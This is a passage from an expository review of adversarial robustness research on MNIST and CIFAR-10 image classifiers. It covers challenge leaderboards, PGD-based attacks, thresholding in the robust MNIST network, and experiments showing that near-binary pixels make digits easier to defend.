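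Restarts help because PGD climbs toward a nearby peak of the loss, and the peak it reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose only one random starting point in a thousand leads PGD to a change that makes the model misclassify an image. Fifty restarts would find such a change about 5% of the time, and 1,800 restarts would find one about 83% of the time.

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tuned ordinary PGD, for example by starting with large steps and shrinking them, and ran 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points. This reduced accuracy to 88.21%, lower than any entry on the leaderboard at the time.

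Gowal and colleagues introduced an attack, MultiTargeted, that changes what PGD maximizes. At each restart, it picks one wrong digit and searches for a change to the image that raises that digit's score above the correct digit's. This can find errors that ordinary PGD misses. In their example, a classifier has one input and three classes, and moving the input to the left can produce an error but moving it to the right cannot. If ordinary PGD starts on the right, it may move toward a wrong class whose score never exceeds the correct one's. With two random starts, ordinary PGD succeeds 75% of the time, while trying each wrong class in turn always succeeds.

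MultiTargeted did not beat ordinary PGD with restarts on the MNIST network. With equal computation, the network kept 88.43% accuracy under MultiTargeted and 88.21% under PGD. Gowal and colleagues explain that the network's outputs bend sharply close to the test images, so the loss has many separate peaks and the attacker needs many starting points. The bends plausibly come from the network's first layer, which acts as a set of thresholds.

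In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) looked for better starting points. They observed that random changes to the pixels often leave the network's ten scores almost the same, so the restarts are less varied than they seem. Their method picks a random direction for the scores, takes a couple of gradient steps to push the scores that way, and then runs ordinary PGD from the resulting image. With more steps and restarts, this gave the 88.13% of February 2020. At equal computation with 20 restarts, though, it lowered accuracy on MNIST only from 90.31% to 90.21%.

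Two further attacks searched the permitted changes differently. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), which lowered the model's accuracy to 88.79%, optimizes over a distribution of altered images rather than each image separately. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) adds calculated bounds on the network's outputs to a gradient-based search. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. The interval attack found higher losses, and its paper concludes that PGD is "not the ultimate first-order adversary". The difference in accuracy was small, however. The interval attack lowered accuracy to 88.42%, and well-tuned PGD did slightly better. The conjecture was therefore too strong about the loss, but it was a good guide to how many images an attacker could get misclassified.

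The leaderboard also provides evidence against gradient masking as the main source of the network's robustness. Square Attack, which searches by random trial and uses no gradients, lowered the network's accuracy to 88.25% in January 2020. If gradient masking had been hiding many adversarial examples, Square Attack should have found far more of them than PGD did. The sharp bends did make short attacks less effective. A single run of PGD overstated robust accuracy by more than four points, but repeated runs removed most of this error.

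Each of these scores is only an upper bound, so the true value could be below 88%. To see how much their attacks were missing, Gowal and colleagues combined three of them and counted an image as broken if any one succeeded. Accuracy fell to 88.18%, only three images lower than under the best single attack. If each attack had been missing many adversarial examples at random, combining them should have lowered accuracy further. But all three are versions of PGD and could miss the same adversarial examples, so the similar result from Square Attack is useful additional evidence.

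### The companion challenge on CIFAR-10

*cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was the same kind of contest for their network that classifies photographs. Entrants could change each color value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The organizers posted their first attacks on 12 July 2017 and released the network's weights on 10 December. The table compares results for the two secret networks, mostly from the leaderboards.

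| Attack | Accuracy left on MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Best transferred attack, no queries | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| SignHunter, up to 5,000 queries per image | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
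| MultiTargeted, combined with ordinary PGD | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with varied starting scores | 88.13% | 44.00% |

The white-box figures for CIFAR-10 were about as stable as those for MNIST. The paper had reported 45.8%, and by 2020 the best white-box attack had lowered this to 44.00%. The gap between the two datasets also hardly changed, from 43.5 points in the original paper to about 44 points after years of stronger attacks. Weak attacks on MNIST therefore do not explain why digits had looked so much easier to defend.

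Different improvements to the attacks mattered on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, while a single restart of MultiTargeted for each wrong class did better than hundreds of ordinary ones. They attribute this to the CIFAR-10 networks being almost linear close to each photograph, which makes aiming at the right class more important than starting in many places. Varied starting scores also helped more than on MNIST, lowering accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% at equal computation. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that this is because the larger CIFAR-10 network has more nonlinear layers. That is hard to reconcile with Gowal and colleagues' measurements, which show that the MNIST network is less linear near its test images, so the reason remains unclear.

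The effects of transferred attacks also differed between CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, an attack computed on the public adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 63.39%, while one computed on the network with ordinary training reduced it only to 85.23%. On MNIST, the attack computed on the network with ordinary training was stronger, leaving 96.08% accuracy compared with 97.33% for the best attack computed on the adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained networks seem to share many weaknesses on photographs but few on digits.

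The black-box contest on CIFAR-10 also shows that an unbeaten score can be weak evidence of robustness. The leaderboard lists only the organizers' own four attacks, the strongest of which reduced accuracy to 63.39%, still the best result in February 2019. SignHunter then reduced accuracy to 47.16% without gradients, close to what white-box attacks had achieved. The earlier figure had lasted because few people had tried to beat it and because transferred attacks are weak.

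### What readers could conclude

The MNIST challenge met its stated goal of clarifying how robust networks could be on MNIST. Outsiders had the weights and years to attack the network, and used up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image, but they found little that the original authors had missed. Few defenses of that period were tested as thoroughly.

Some people read more into the result than it showed. *ReabsNet* (2017), a paper on another defense, cites the leaderboards as evidence that the network is "very robust to adversarial attacks", without mentioning a budget in that sentence. In that paper's own experiments, the network withstood at least 93% of the examples from every attack tested when changes stayed below 0.3, but only 15% of those from one attack when the limit was 0.6. Part of that drop was unavoidable at a budget above 0.5, but a much smaller increase was enough to defeat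 the network. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that a pretrained MNIST network from the challenge had 93.71% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 and 0.02% at ε = 0.4.

Training at the larger budget did not solve this problem. Sharma and Chen (2017) repeated the adversarial training with different budgets in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. At ε = 0.3, the network had 98.16% accuracy on clean images and 91.14% under the attack used in training. At ε = 0.4, both accuracies were 11.35%. This matches the share of test images that show the digit 1 (1,135 of 10,000), so the network had most likely learned to answer "1" every time. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they trained very small networks against PGD. A threshold at 0.5 would still stop most changes of 0.4, so the failure shows a limit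 of the training procedure, not of what a classifier could do.

Sharma and Chen objected mainly to the rules. They called the ℓ∞ limit "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker", because people may hardly notice a large change to a few pixels, while a change of 0.3 to every pixel is plainly visible. Attacks that ignored the limit succeeded, and *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) reports one that reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 9.79%. Such results show that a high position on the leaderboard was no evidence of robustness to changes the rules excluded. The 2018 paper calls the comparison with the leaderboard "a bit unfair", and the results do not refute the original claim, which concerned only changes within the limit.

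Later contests loosened the rules. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) described a contest in which attackers could submit any image from the classes in question, including rotated images and ordinary photographs that a model happened to get wrong. Researchers could also enter as defenders with their own classifiers, so the contest did not depend on a single network. Allowing any image comes closer to what a real attacker might do, but somebody then has to judge what each submitted image shows. With a fixed limit on how much an image can be changed, a short program can check that an entry is valid, and the original label is assumed to remain correct.

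A contest with one fixed threat model is most useful for trying to disprove a specific accuracy figure. A single strong attack can show that the figure is too high, and years of failed attacks make it more credible. But the score doesn't show whether a network does well because of its training method or because its dataset is easy to defend. The 88% accuracy on MNIST was compatible with both explanations, and the 44% on CIFAR-10 was a reason to take the second seriously. To tell them apart, researchers had to examine the network itself, which they could do once the organizers released its weights.

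## What had the robust MNIST network learned?

The challenge network had learned to threshold its input. Mądry and colleagues inspected its weights and found that the first layer turns a digit into three thresholded copies. Thresholding can account for most of the network's robustness, but not all of it. In the two most thorough tests, ordinary networks with thresholded input kept 64% and 75% accuracy at ε = 0.3, while the adversarially trained challenge network kept 88% and 90%.

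### Three copies of the image

Mądry and colleagues compared three networks of the same design. One had ordinary training. The other two, the public and secret networks of the challenge, were trained adversarially and differed only in their random starting weights. Both adversarially trained networks used only three of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of those filters had a single nonzero weight.

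A filter normally multiplies every pixel in a small patch by a weight and adds up the results, so many small changes can add up to a large one. A filter with one nonzero weight, α, has nothing to add up. It just copies the image and multiplies every pixel by α. The layer then subtracts a constant β and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A pixel with value x becomes

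ReLU(αx − β)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in ReLU(αx − β). A background pixel of 0 gives −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.3, the result is −0.1, which ReLU also turns into 0. The output is 0 for every pixel up to β/α, so an attacker with budget ε cannot change the output for any pixel that starts at or below β/α − ε. Most of an MNIST image is empty background, so this protects a large part of the input.

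A single filter does not protect bright pixels in this way. With the same constants, it outputs 0.6 for a pixel of full ink but only 0.3 when that pixel is lowered to 0.7. A later layer can correct this by subtracting one thresholded copy from another. The table shows the effect for thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7.

| Pixel value x | ReLU(x − 0.3) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
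| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The difference is flat at both ends of the pixel range. A background pixel gives 0 even if the attacker raises it by 0.3, and an ink pixel gives 0.4 even if the attacker lowers it by 0.3. The attacker can still change the difference only at gray pixels. Three copies with different thresholds would let the challenge network do the same.

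### The later layers

The second layer of the adversarially trained networks also has many weights near zero, while the rest cover a much wider range than in the network with ordinary training. Most of this layer's connections have no effect, because 29 of the 32 copies it receives from the first layer are empty.

In the last layer, the weights look much the same in all three networks, but the biases do not. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a digit's score regardless of the image. In the two adversarially trained networks, the biases differ widely between digits, in almost the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to fake, so the network learns to require stronger evidence before choosing them. This is plausible, but the weights alone are not enough to confirm it.

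Adversarial training produced these features without anyone programming them in, and it did so twice from different random starts, so they are unlikely to be an accident. But finding thresholds in a robust network does not show how much of its robustness depends on them. Measuring that requires testing a network that has thresholds but was not adversarially trained.

### Thresholds built by hand

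The idea of thresholding digits as a defense predates the challenge. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that systems for reading handwriting usually convert a scanned page to black and white first, and that the makers of MNIST did something similar when they prepared the digits. The resulting images contain little gray, so a network trained on them handles gray poorly. The paper suggests that this alone may explain almost all the success of adversarial examples on MNIST.

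Mądry and colleagues tried building the learned features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

Others had far better results with just a threshold at the input. Tramèr and colleagues considered their thresholded network, which had an error rate of at most 11.4%, about as robust as the challenge network. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports 74.64% accuracy for a network with the challenge network's design and a threshold at 0.5 in front of it. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports 64% for a similar network.

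| Source | What came before the ordinary network | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Hand-built copies of the learned features | PGD | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Rounding to 0 or 1 | Iterative FGSM | At least 88.6% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Rounding to 0 or 1 | PGD with momentum, 20 restarts | 74.64% |
| Schott and colleagues | Rounding to 0 or 1 | Best of nine kinds of attack for each image | 64% |

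Schmidt and colleagues tested a threshold layer closer to the one the challenge network had learned. They replaced the first layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), which are the two in the earlier table when ε is 0.3. With ε set to 0.1 and ordinary training, the network came close to the best robustness then known against changes of 0.1. When they combined the layer with adversarial training, the network needed fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The original network could have learned the same two filters, so fixing them added no new ability and only removed the need to learn them.

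### Soft and hard thresholds

The hand-built networks most likely failed because their thresholds were soft. A hard threshold such as rounding turns every pixel into 0 or 1, but the output of ReLU(αx − β) still varies with the pixel's value once that value is above the cutoff.

With a hard threshold at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip only about 47 pixels. By flipping those, Schott and colleagues fooled their network on at most 36% of images. An attack that succeeds on every image must have been able to exploit much more than this. Copies of the learned filters would have allowed that, because each copy passes on changes to ink pixels. A later layer can cancel these changes by subtracting one copy from another. Adversarial training encourages this cancellation, but ordinary training does not, because clean images contain no such changes.

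Schmidt and colleagues' result fits this explanation only partly. Their thresholds were also soft, and ordinary training was enough. But their perturbation budget was a third as large, and they set both thresholds to match it. Against a change of 0.3, a threshold at 0.1 would let a background pixel rise from 0 to 0.2. They also tested with 20-step PGD, which is a fairly weak attack.

Which kind of threshold blocks more of the change depends on the pixel. A hard threshold lets fewer pixels change, but those that do flip completely between background and ink. With the pair of soft thresholds in the table, nearly every gray pixel changes somewhat, but a pixel at 0.5 can move by only half the range between background and ink in either direction.

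### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

Rounding also makes a network harder to test, because it masks the gradient by making it zero almost everywhere. To get around this, attackers round the image as usual when they compute the network's answer, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. Schott and colleagues used this method, known as the straight-through estimator. To attack the network that combined a threshold with adversarial training, Eykholt and colleagues used a more general version, which replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation.

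If the attacker wants to brighten a gray pixel with value 0.4, the borrowed gradient points upward, and after ten steps of 0.01 the pixel reaches 0.5 and rounds to 1. Following the same gradient moves a background pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which still rounds to 0. This doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change other pixels, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. The borrowed gradient can sometimes point the wrong way, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip changes the rounded pixel by 1.

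Other ways of finding a direction can fail. Schott and colleagues also ran their iterative attack with gradients estimated by changing pixels slightly and watching the output. This version found no adversarial example of any size for at least half of the images, whereas with the straight-through estimator the median change needed was only 0.36.

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues must have had some way past the rounding step, because with a gradient of zero it would have left the error rate near that on clean images, about 1%, rather than raising it to 11.4%. The attack may still have been weak. It left the network with 88.6% accuracy, while an attack of the same type left the network of Schott and colleagues with 70%, although differences between the two networks could also have contributed.

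The soft thresholds in an adversarially trained network can also hide gradients. A background pixel lies on the flat part of the ReLU, so its gradient is zero even if changing the pixel to full ink would change the network's answer. This doesn't affect a test with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, because the attacker couldn't raise the pixel far enough anyway. But when the budget allows large changes to a few pixels, the zero gradients can make the network look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks mask gradients from attacks in other norms.

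### How strong the attacks were

Schott and colleagues calculated their thresholded network's accuracy of 64% by counting an image as an error if any attack on it succeeded. Each kind of attack alone left accuracy between 67% and 85%. They also made the change in each adversarial example smaller after the attack, without altering the network's answer. If the attack had pushed a pixel across the cutoff, they moved it back to exactly 0.5, and they returned every other pixel to its original value. For example, an attack that raises a pixel from 0.3 to 0.65 exceeds the budget of 0.3, but the correction reduces the change to 0.2.

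Transferred attacks were the weakest, leaving accuracy at 85%. Changes computed on a smooth copy of the network are spread over the whole image, and most are too small to move a pixel past the cutoff. Coutinho and colleagues found a similar result with their binary classifiers. At ε = 0.15, between 4% and 9% of the images that fooled a smooth copy also fooled a classifier with one threshold per pixel. An attack that queried the classifier and moved one pixel at a time just past a threshold succeeded on 62% of images. Its higher success rate is not due only to a better method, because its ℓ2 budget of 3 permits much larger changes to single pixels.

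Restarts matter here too. Eykholt and colleagues' thresholded network had 80% accuracy against a single run of PGD during training, but only 74.64% against PGD with 20 restarts in the final test. The 64% that Schott and colleagues reported is probably the best guide to what a threshold achieves without adversarial training, and a better attack could lower it.

### What adversarial training added

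Eykholt and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested four networks of the same design with the same attack settings. They adversarially trained two of the networks with a budget of 0.3, and also tested all four at larger budgets.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.17% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold, ordinary training | 98.93% | 74.64% | 64.11% |
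| Adversarial training (challenge network) | 98.04% | 89.72% | 34.88% |
| Threshold and adversarial training | 99.29% | 91.14% | 87.13% |

At ε = 0.3, the threshold alone achieves 83% of the accuracy of adversarial training. Schott and colleagues reported 64% for the threshold and 88% for adversarial training, which makes the share 73%.

Adversarial training still helps a network that already has a threshold, raising its accuracy by 16.5 points. The threshold already takes care of the background and the solid ink, so the improvement must come from how the network handles the gray pixels along the edges of strokes. It has presumably learned to give the same answer when an attacker makes strokes a little thicker or thinner. Adding a threshold to an adversarially trained network gains only 1.4 points, as one would expect if the network had already learned its own thresholds. That gain may not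 be real, because far fewer people have attacked the combined network than the challenge network.

The order changes at ε = 0.35, where the threshold alone beats adversarial training by 29 points. Schott and colleagues also measured the smallest change that fools each network on each image. The median was 0.34 for both their thresholded network and the challenge network, compared with 0.08 for an undefended one, so by this measure adversarial training did no better than a threshold. The thresholded network loses accuracy gradually as more gray pixels come within reach of the cutoff, while the challenge network holds up until 0.3 and then collapses, probably because it learned thresholds just high enough for the attacks it trained on. Once an attacker can pass those thresholds, it can use every background pixel.

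*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy MNIST model with thresholded inputs as robust to changes of up to about 0.5. This is right for pixels that start at 0 or 1, but too high for real digits, which also have gray pixels. With changes of up to 0.34, the median given above, the gray pixels are enough to fool an ordinary network with thresholded inputs on half of the images.

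Much of the time spent on adversarial training on MNIST seems to go into learning the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues had asked why the method takes so much effort when such a simple solution exists. In experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training took 273 minutes to reach 90% accuracy against a single run of PGD, but 19 minutes when a threshold was already in place.

There is no such shortcut on photographs, and Schmidt and colleagues' threshold layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training still raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. The method can therefore teach a network more than thresholding, but this network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs.

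## Do near-binary pixels explain why MNIST is easier to defend?

Near-binary pixels explain much of why MNIST is easier to defend than CIFAR-10. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs toward 0 and 1, and the robust accuracy of networks trained on them rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. The networks made almost all the remaining errors even without an attack. Image size, the amount of training data and the task itself also contribute, but each explains less of the gap than the pixel values do.

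### Changing the pixels and keeping the task

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so a direct comparison cannot show which difference matters. Ding and colleagues therefore converted each dataset into several versions that differed only in their pixel values, and trained new networks on each version. The attacker changed the images after the conversion, so the experiment measured how easy each version is to defend, not how well the conversion works as a defense.

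The researchers blurred the digits to make them less binary. They set each pixel to the larger of its original value and the average of the s-by-s square of pixels around it, so the ink stays at full strength while the background next to it turns gray. They also made a binarized version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

To make photographs more binary, they applied an operation they call saturation to each pixel value x:

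x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

With p = 2 nothing changes, and with p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1. Values of p in between push pixels away from 0.5. For example, p = 16 turns 0.45 into 0.125 and 0.55 into 0.875. Their difference grows from 0.1 to 0.75, or from about 3 to 24 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

The table gives the main results. The MNIST networks had the same design as the challenge network and faced 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 networks faced 10 steps at 8/255.

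| Version | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blurred with s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, blurred with s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blurred with s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
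| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

These attacks were fairly weak, and stronger ones would lower the robust accuracies somewhat, but the trend is clear in both datasets. Blurring the digits lowered robust accuracy by 12 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy under ordinary training. Saturating the photographs raised robust accuracy.

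The result for p = ∞ is the least surprising, because a threshold can completely protect fully binary images. Rounding also removed a lot of information, so even ordinary training reached only 80.3% accuracy. The results for p = 8 and p = 16 are more informative, because these images kept nearly everything that identifies their class. Ordinary networks still classified about 93% of them correctly, yet robust accuracy was about 35 points higher than on the original photographs. At p = 16, the attack changed the network's prediction on only 1.6% of images, compared with 56.4% of the originals.

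Robust accuracy leveled off near 80%, which is also the accuracy of an ordinary network on fully binarized photographs. The two figures probably match because saturation squeezes the finer shades together. At p = 16, original values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.97 and 0.99. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make those two values equal but cannot move either past 0.5. A robust network can then rely on little more than which side of 0.5 each value lies on, and that is enough to classify about 80% of the photographs correctly.

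Blurring had a smaller effect than saturation, perhaps because it left the digits close to binary. Ding and colleagues measured how far an attacker can change each pixel. A pixel in the middle of the range can move by ε in both directions, while a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one. Their figures imply that the attacker can move the equivalent of 8% of pixels in both directions in the original digits, 16% in digits blurred with s = 5, and 97% in the original photographs.

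### Clothing with and without shades of gray

Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of grayscale pictures of clothing with the same image size, number of classes and number of images as MNIST, but many of its pixels are gray. Ding and colleagues trained networks on it with their MNIST settings, then repeated the experiment on a version processed by an edge detector, which reduces each garment to black and white outlines.

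| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify than the full pictures but much easier to defend. Both versions show the same garments, so image size, number of classes and number of training images cannot explain the 21-point difference in robust accuracy. Pixel values are the most obvious explanation, although edge detection also removes shading and texture that a network might otherwise rely on.

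Ding and colleagues conclude that a replacement for MNIST has to be "harder in the right way". The outlines would be a poor replacement, because an ordinary network makes more mistakes on them while an attacker gains almost nothing. Fashion-MNIST itself behaves more like CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on it by more than 11 points, and an attack then lowers accuracy by another 16.

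The same paper also used a training method that produces a proof of robustness, so the results do not depend on the strength of any attack. On binarized MNIST, a small network trained this way had a robust error of at most 3.00% at ε = 0.3 and a clean accuracy of 97.65%. On the original digits, the method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%, and on CIFAR-10 the bound was higher still. Rounding the few gray pixels in each digit therefore made a large difference to what could be proved. The true robust error on the original digits may be lower than 37.70%, because the method counts an image as an error whenever it fails to find a proof.

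### Rounding the pixels of five datasets

Chen and colleagues left the datasets unchanged and rounded each image before it entered the network, after the attacker had altered it. Their attack used a smooth approximation of the rounding step. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and a subset of ImageNet. The table shows results for ordinary networks with two-level rounding. They retrained every network except the ImageNet one on rounded images.

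| Dataset | Budget (ε) | Robust accuracy without rounding | Clean accuracy with two levels | Robust accuracy with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.00% | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.00% | 86.44% | 41.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4.20% | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| Traffic signs | 8/255 | 7.83% | 68.70% | 29.60% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 27.50% | 50.80% | 24.40% |

MNIST was the only dataset on which rounding gave high robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is the closest comparison, and the network withstood only half as many attacks there as on MNIST, even though the attack budget was a third as large. Rounding to more levels preserved the photographs but stopped fewer attacks. With eight levels, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 92.27% and robust accuracy fell to 28.13%. With 32 levels, robust accuracy was 6.10%, almost as low as without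 rounding.

Rounding helped adversarially trained networks even less. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, rounding to eight or more levels raised robust accuracy from 45.50% to about 47%, but rounding to two levels lowered it to 38.32%. On traffic signs, rounding to two levels lowered it from 74.34% to 55.30%.

Two-level rounding probably helps less on MNIST than one result suggests. Putting it in front of an adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32%, but after retraining on rounded digits, robust accuracy was only 92.89%. Gradient masking may explain the higher accuracy before retraining. If the network has learned soft thresholds like those of the challenge network, its output is flat for pixels at exactly 0 or 1, and rounding moves every pixel to one of those values.

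### Choosing the levels to fit the data

Evenly spaced levels don't reflect how pixel values are distributed, so Chen and colleagues also tried levels fitted to each dataset. One method takes the most common pixel value in the training images, discards every pixel within a fixed distance of it, and repeats this until it has enough levels. Another, called k-medoids, searches for the set of values that lie closest to all the pixels on average. For color images, each level is a combination of red, green and blue values.

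Fitted levels helped on Fashion-MNIST, where k-medoids raised robust accuracy from 41.41% to 51.53%. They made no real difference on MNIST, because 0 and 1 were already good choices. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with 300 fitted colors reached about 47%, no better than with evenly spaced levels.

This is consistent with rounding working only when pixels form well-separated clusters, as they do in digits. The CIFAR-10 training photographs contain about 4 million distinct colors, and Chen and colleagues saw no separate clusters when they plotted a sample of them.

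They also counted how many different rounded images an attacker can produce from one original. In a typical digit, roughly 47 pixels can change level, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible images, or about 140 trillion. For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph with 300 colors, the number is about 300²⁷⁶, which has 684 digits. A robust classifier could still give all those images the same label, but the robustness would have to come almost entirely from the classifier rather than from rounding.

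For small budgets, there are few enough possible versions of a digit to check every one. If the network labels all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Chen and colleagues used this check to certify 96.43% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, more than the 94.18% that they cite as the best earlier result. The certified share fell to 69.01% at ε = 0.15 and 4.31% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the check would have taken too long for 95.67% of images, so the low share reflects a limit of the computation and is weak evidence about the network's robustness.

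### Room at the limits of the pixel range

A background pixel at 0 cannot become darker, so an attacker can change most MNIST pixels in only one direction, which leaves half the range available on a photograph. This could make digits easier to defend even if no network used a threshold. Ding and colleagues tested the idea by letting PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy stayed at 95.1% on the original digits and fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs. The largest drop was on binarized digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%. They rejected the explanation, and the evidence supports that conclusion for PGD attacks on adversarially trained networks.

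The limits on pixel values do restrict how many ways there are to fool a network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around each test image for the shortest ℓ2 change that fools the network, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. They found more than 50 such directions for every CIFAR-10 image, but fewer than 30 for over 95% of MNIST images. They also tried random combinations of the first six directions on an ordinary MNIST network. In 90% of cases, the network's answer would have changed only outside the permitted pixel range.

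The two findings are compatible because an attacker needs only one direction that fools the network. In experiments by Paiton and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell to 1.77% after a change of length 2 along the best direction, but only to 83.54% after a change of the same length along the fifth-best. Blocking most of the weaker directions therefore does little to stop an attack that finds the best one.

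### Distance between classes

Saturation also moves photographs of different classes further apart, and this greater distance, rather than near-binary pixels, could explain the gain in robustness. Ding and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between classes using the images of each class that lie closest to images of other classes. Across their versions of both datasets, robust accuracy was usually higher when this distance was larger.

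To separate the two explanations, they reduced the contrast of the original and binarized digits until the distance between classes matched that of the blurred digits. They did this by moving every pixel toward 0.5 by the same factor.

| Distance between classes | Blurred digits, robust accuracy | Original digits with less contrast | Binarized digits with less contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
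| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At equal distance, robust accuracy differed by up to 9 points, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. Thresholding predicts this result well. At the lowest contrast in the table, the binarized digits have pixels at about 0.105 and 0.895. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move these only to 0.405 and 0.595, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. By this reasoning, contrast should start to matter only when the two values are less than 0.6 apart, twice the budget. Blurred digits have a larger gap between background and full ink, but they also have many pixels in between, which an attacker can push across the threshold.

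### Image size

A CIFAR-10 photograph has about four times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, so small changes to each number can add up to more. Shafahi and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of size in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. With b = 2, the enlarged images have 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 numbers, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

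Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digits grew. But Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging each pixel into a b×b block does not change what the best possible classifier can achieve, as long as the ℓ2 budget grows from ε to bε. An attacker can copy any change to a small digit into the blocks of the large one, which multiplies the change's length by b. A classifier can average each block before it decides, which divides the length of any change by at least b. With an ℓ∞ budget, the same ε applies at every size because copying and averaging never increase the largest change to any pixel.

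For adversarially trained networks, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network doubled each time the width of the digits doubled, as the theorem predicts. At nearly equal image size, however, networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the greater complexity of photographs, whose neighboring pixels are less alike and whose classes vary more. Complexity in this sense covers more than whether pixels are near-binary, and their experiment does not isolate the effect of near-binary pixels.

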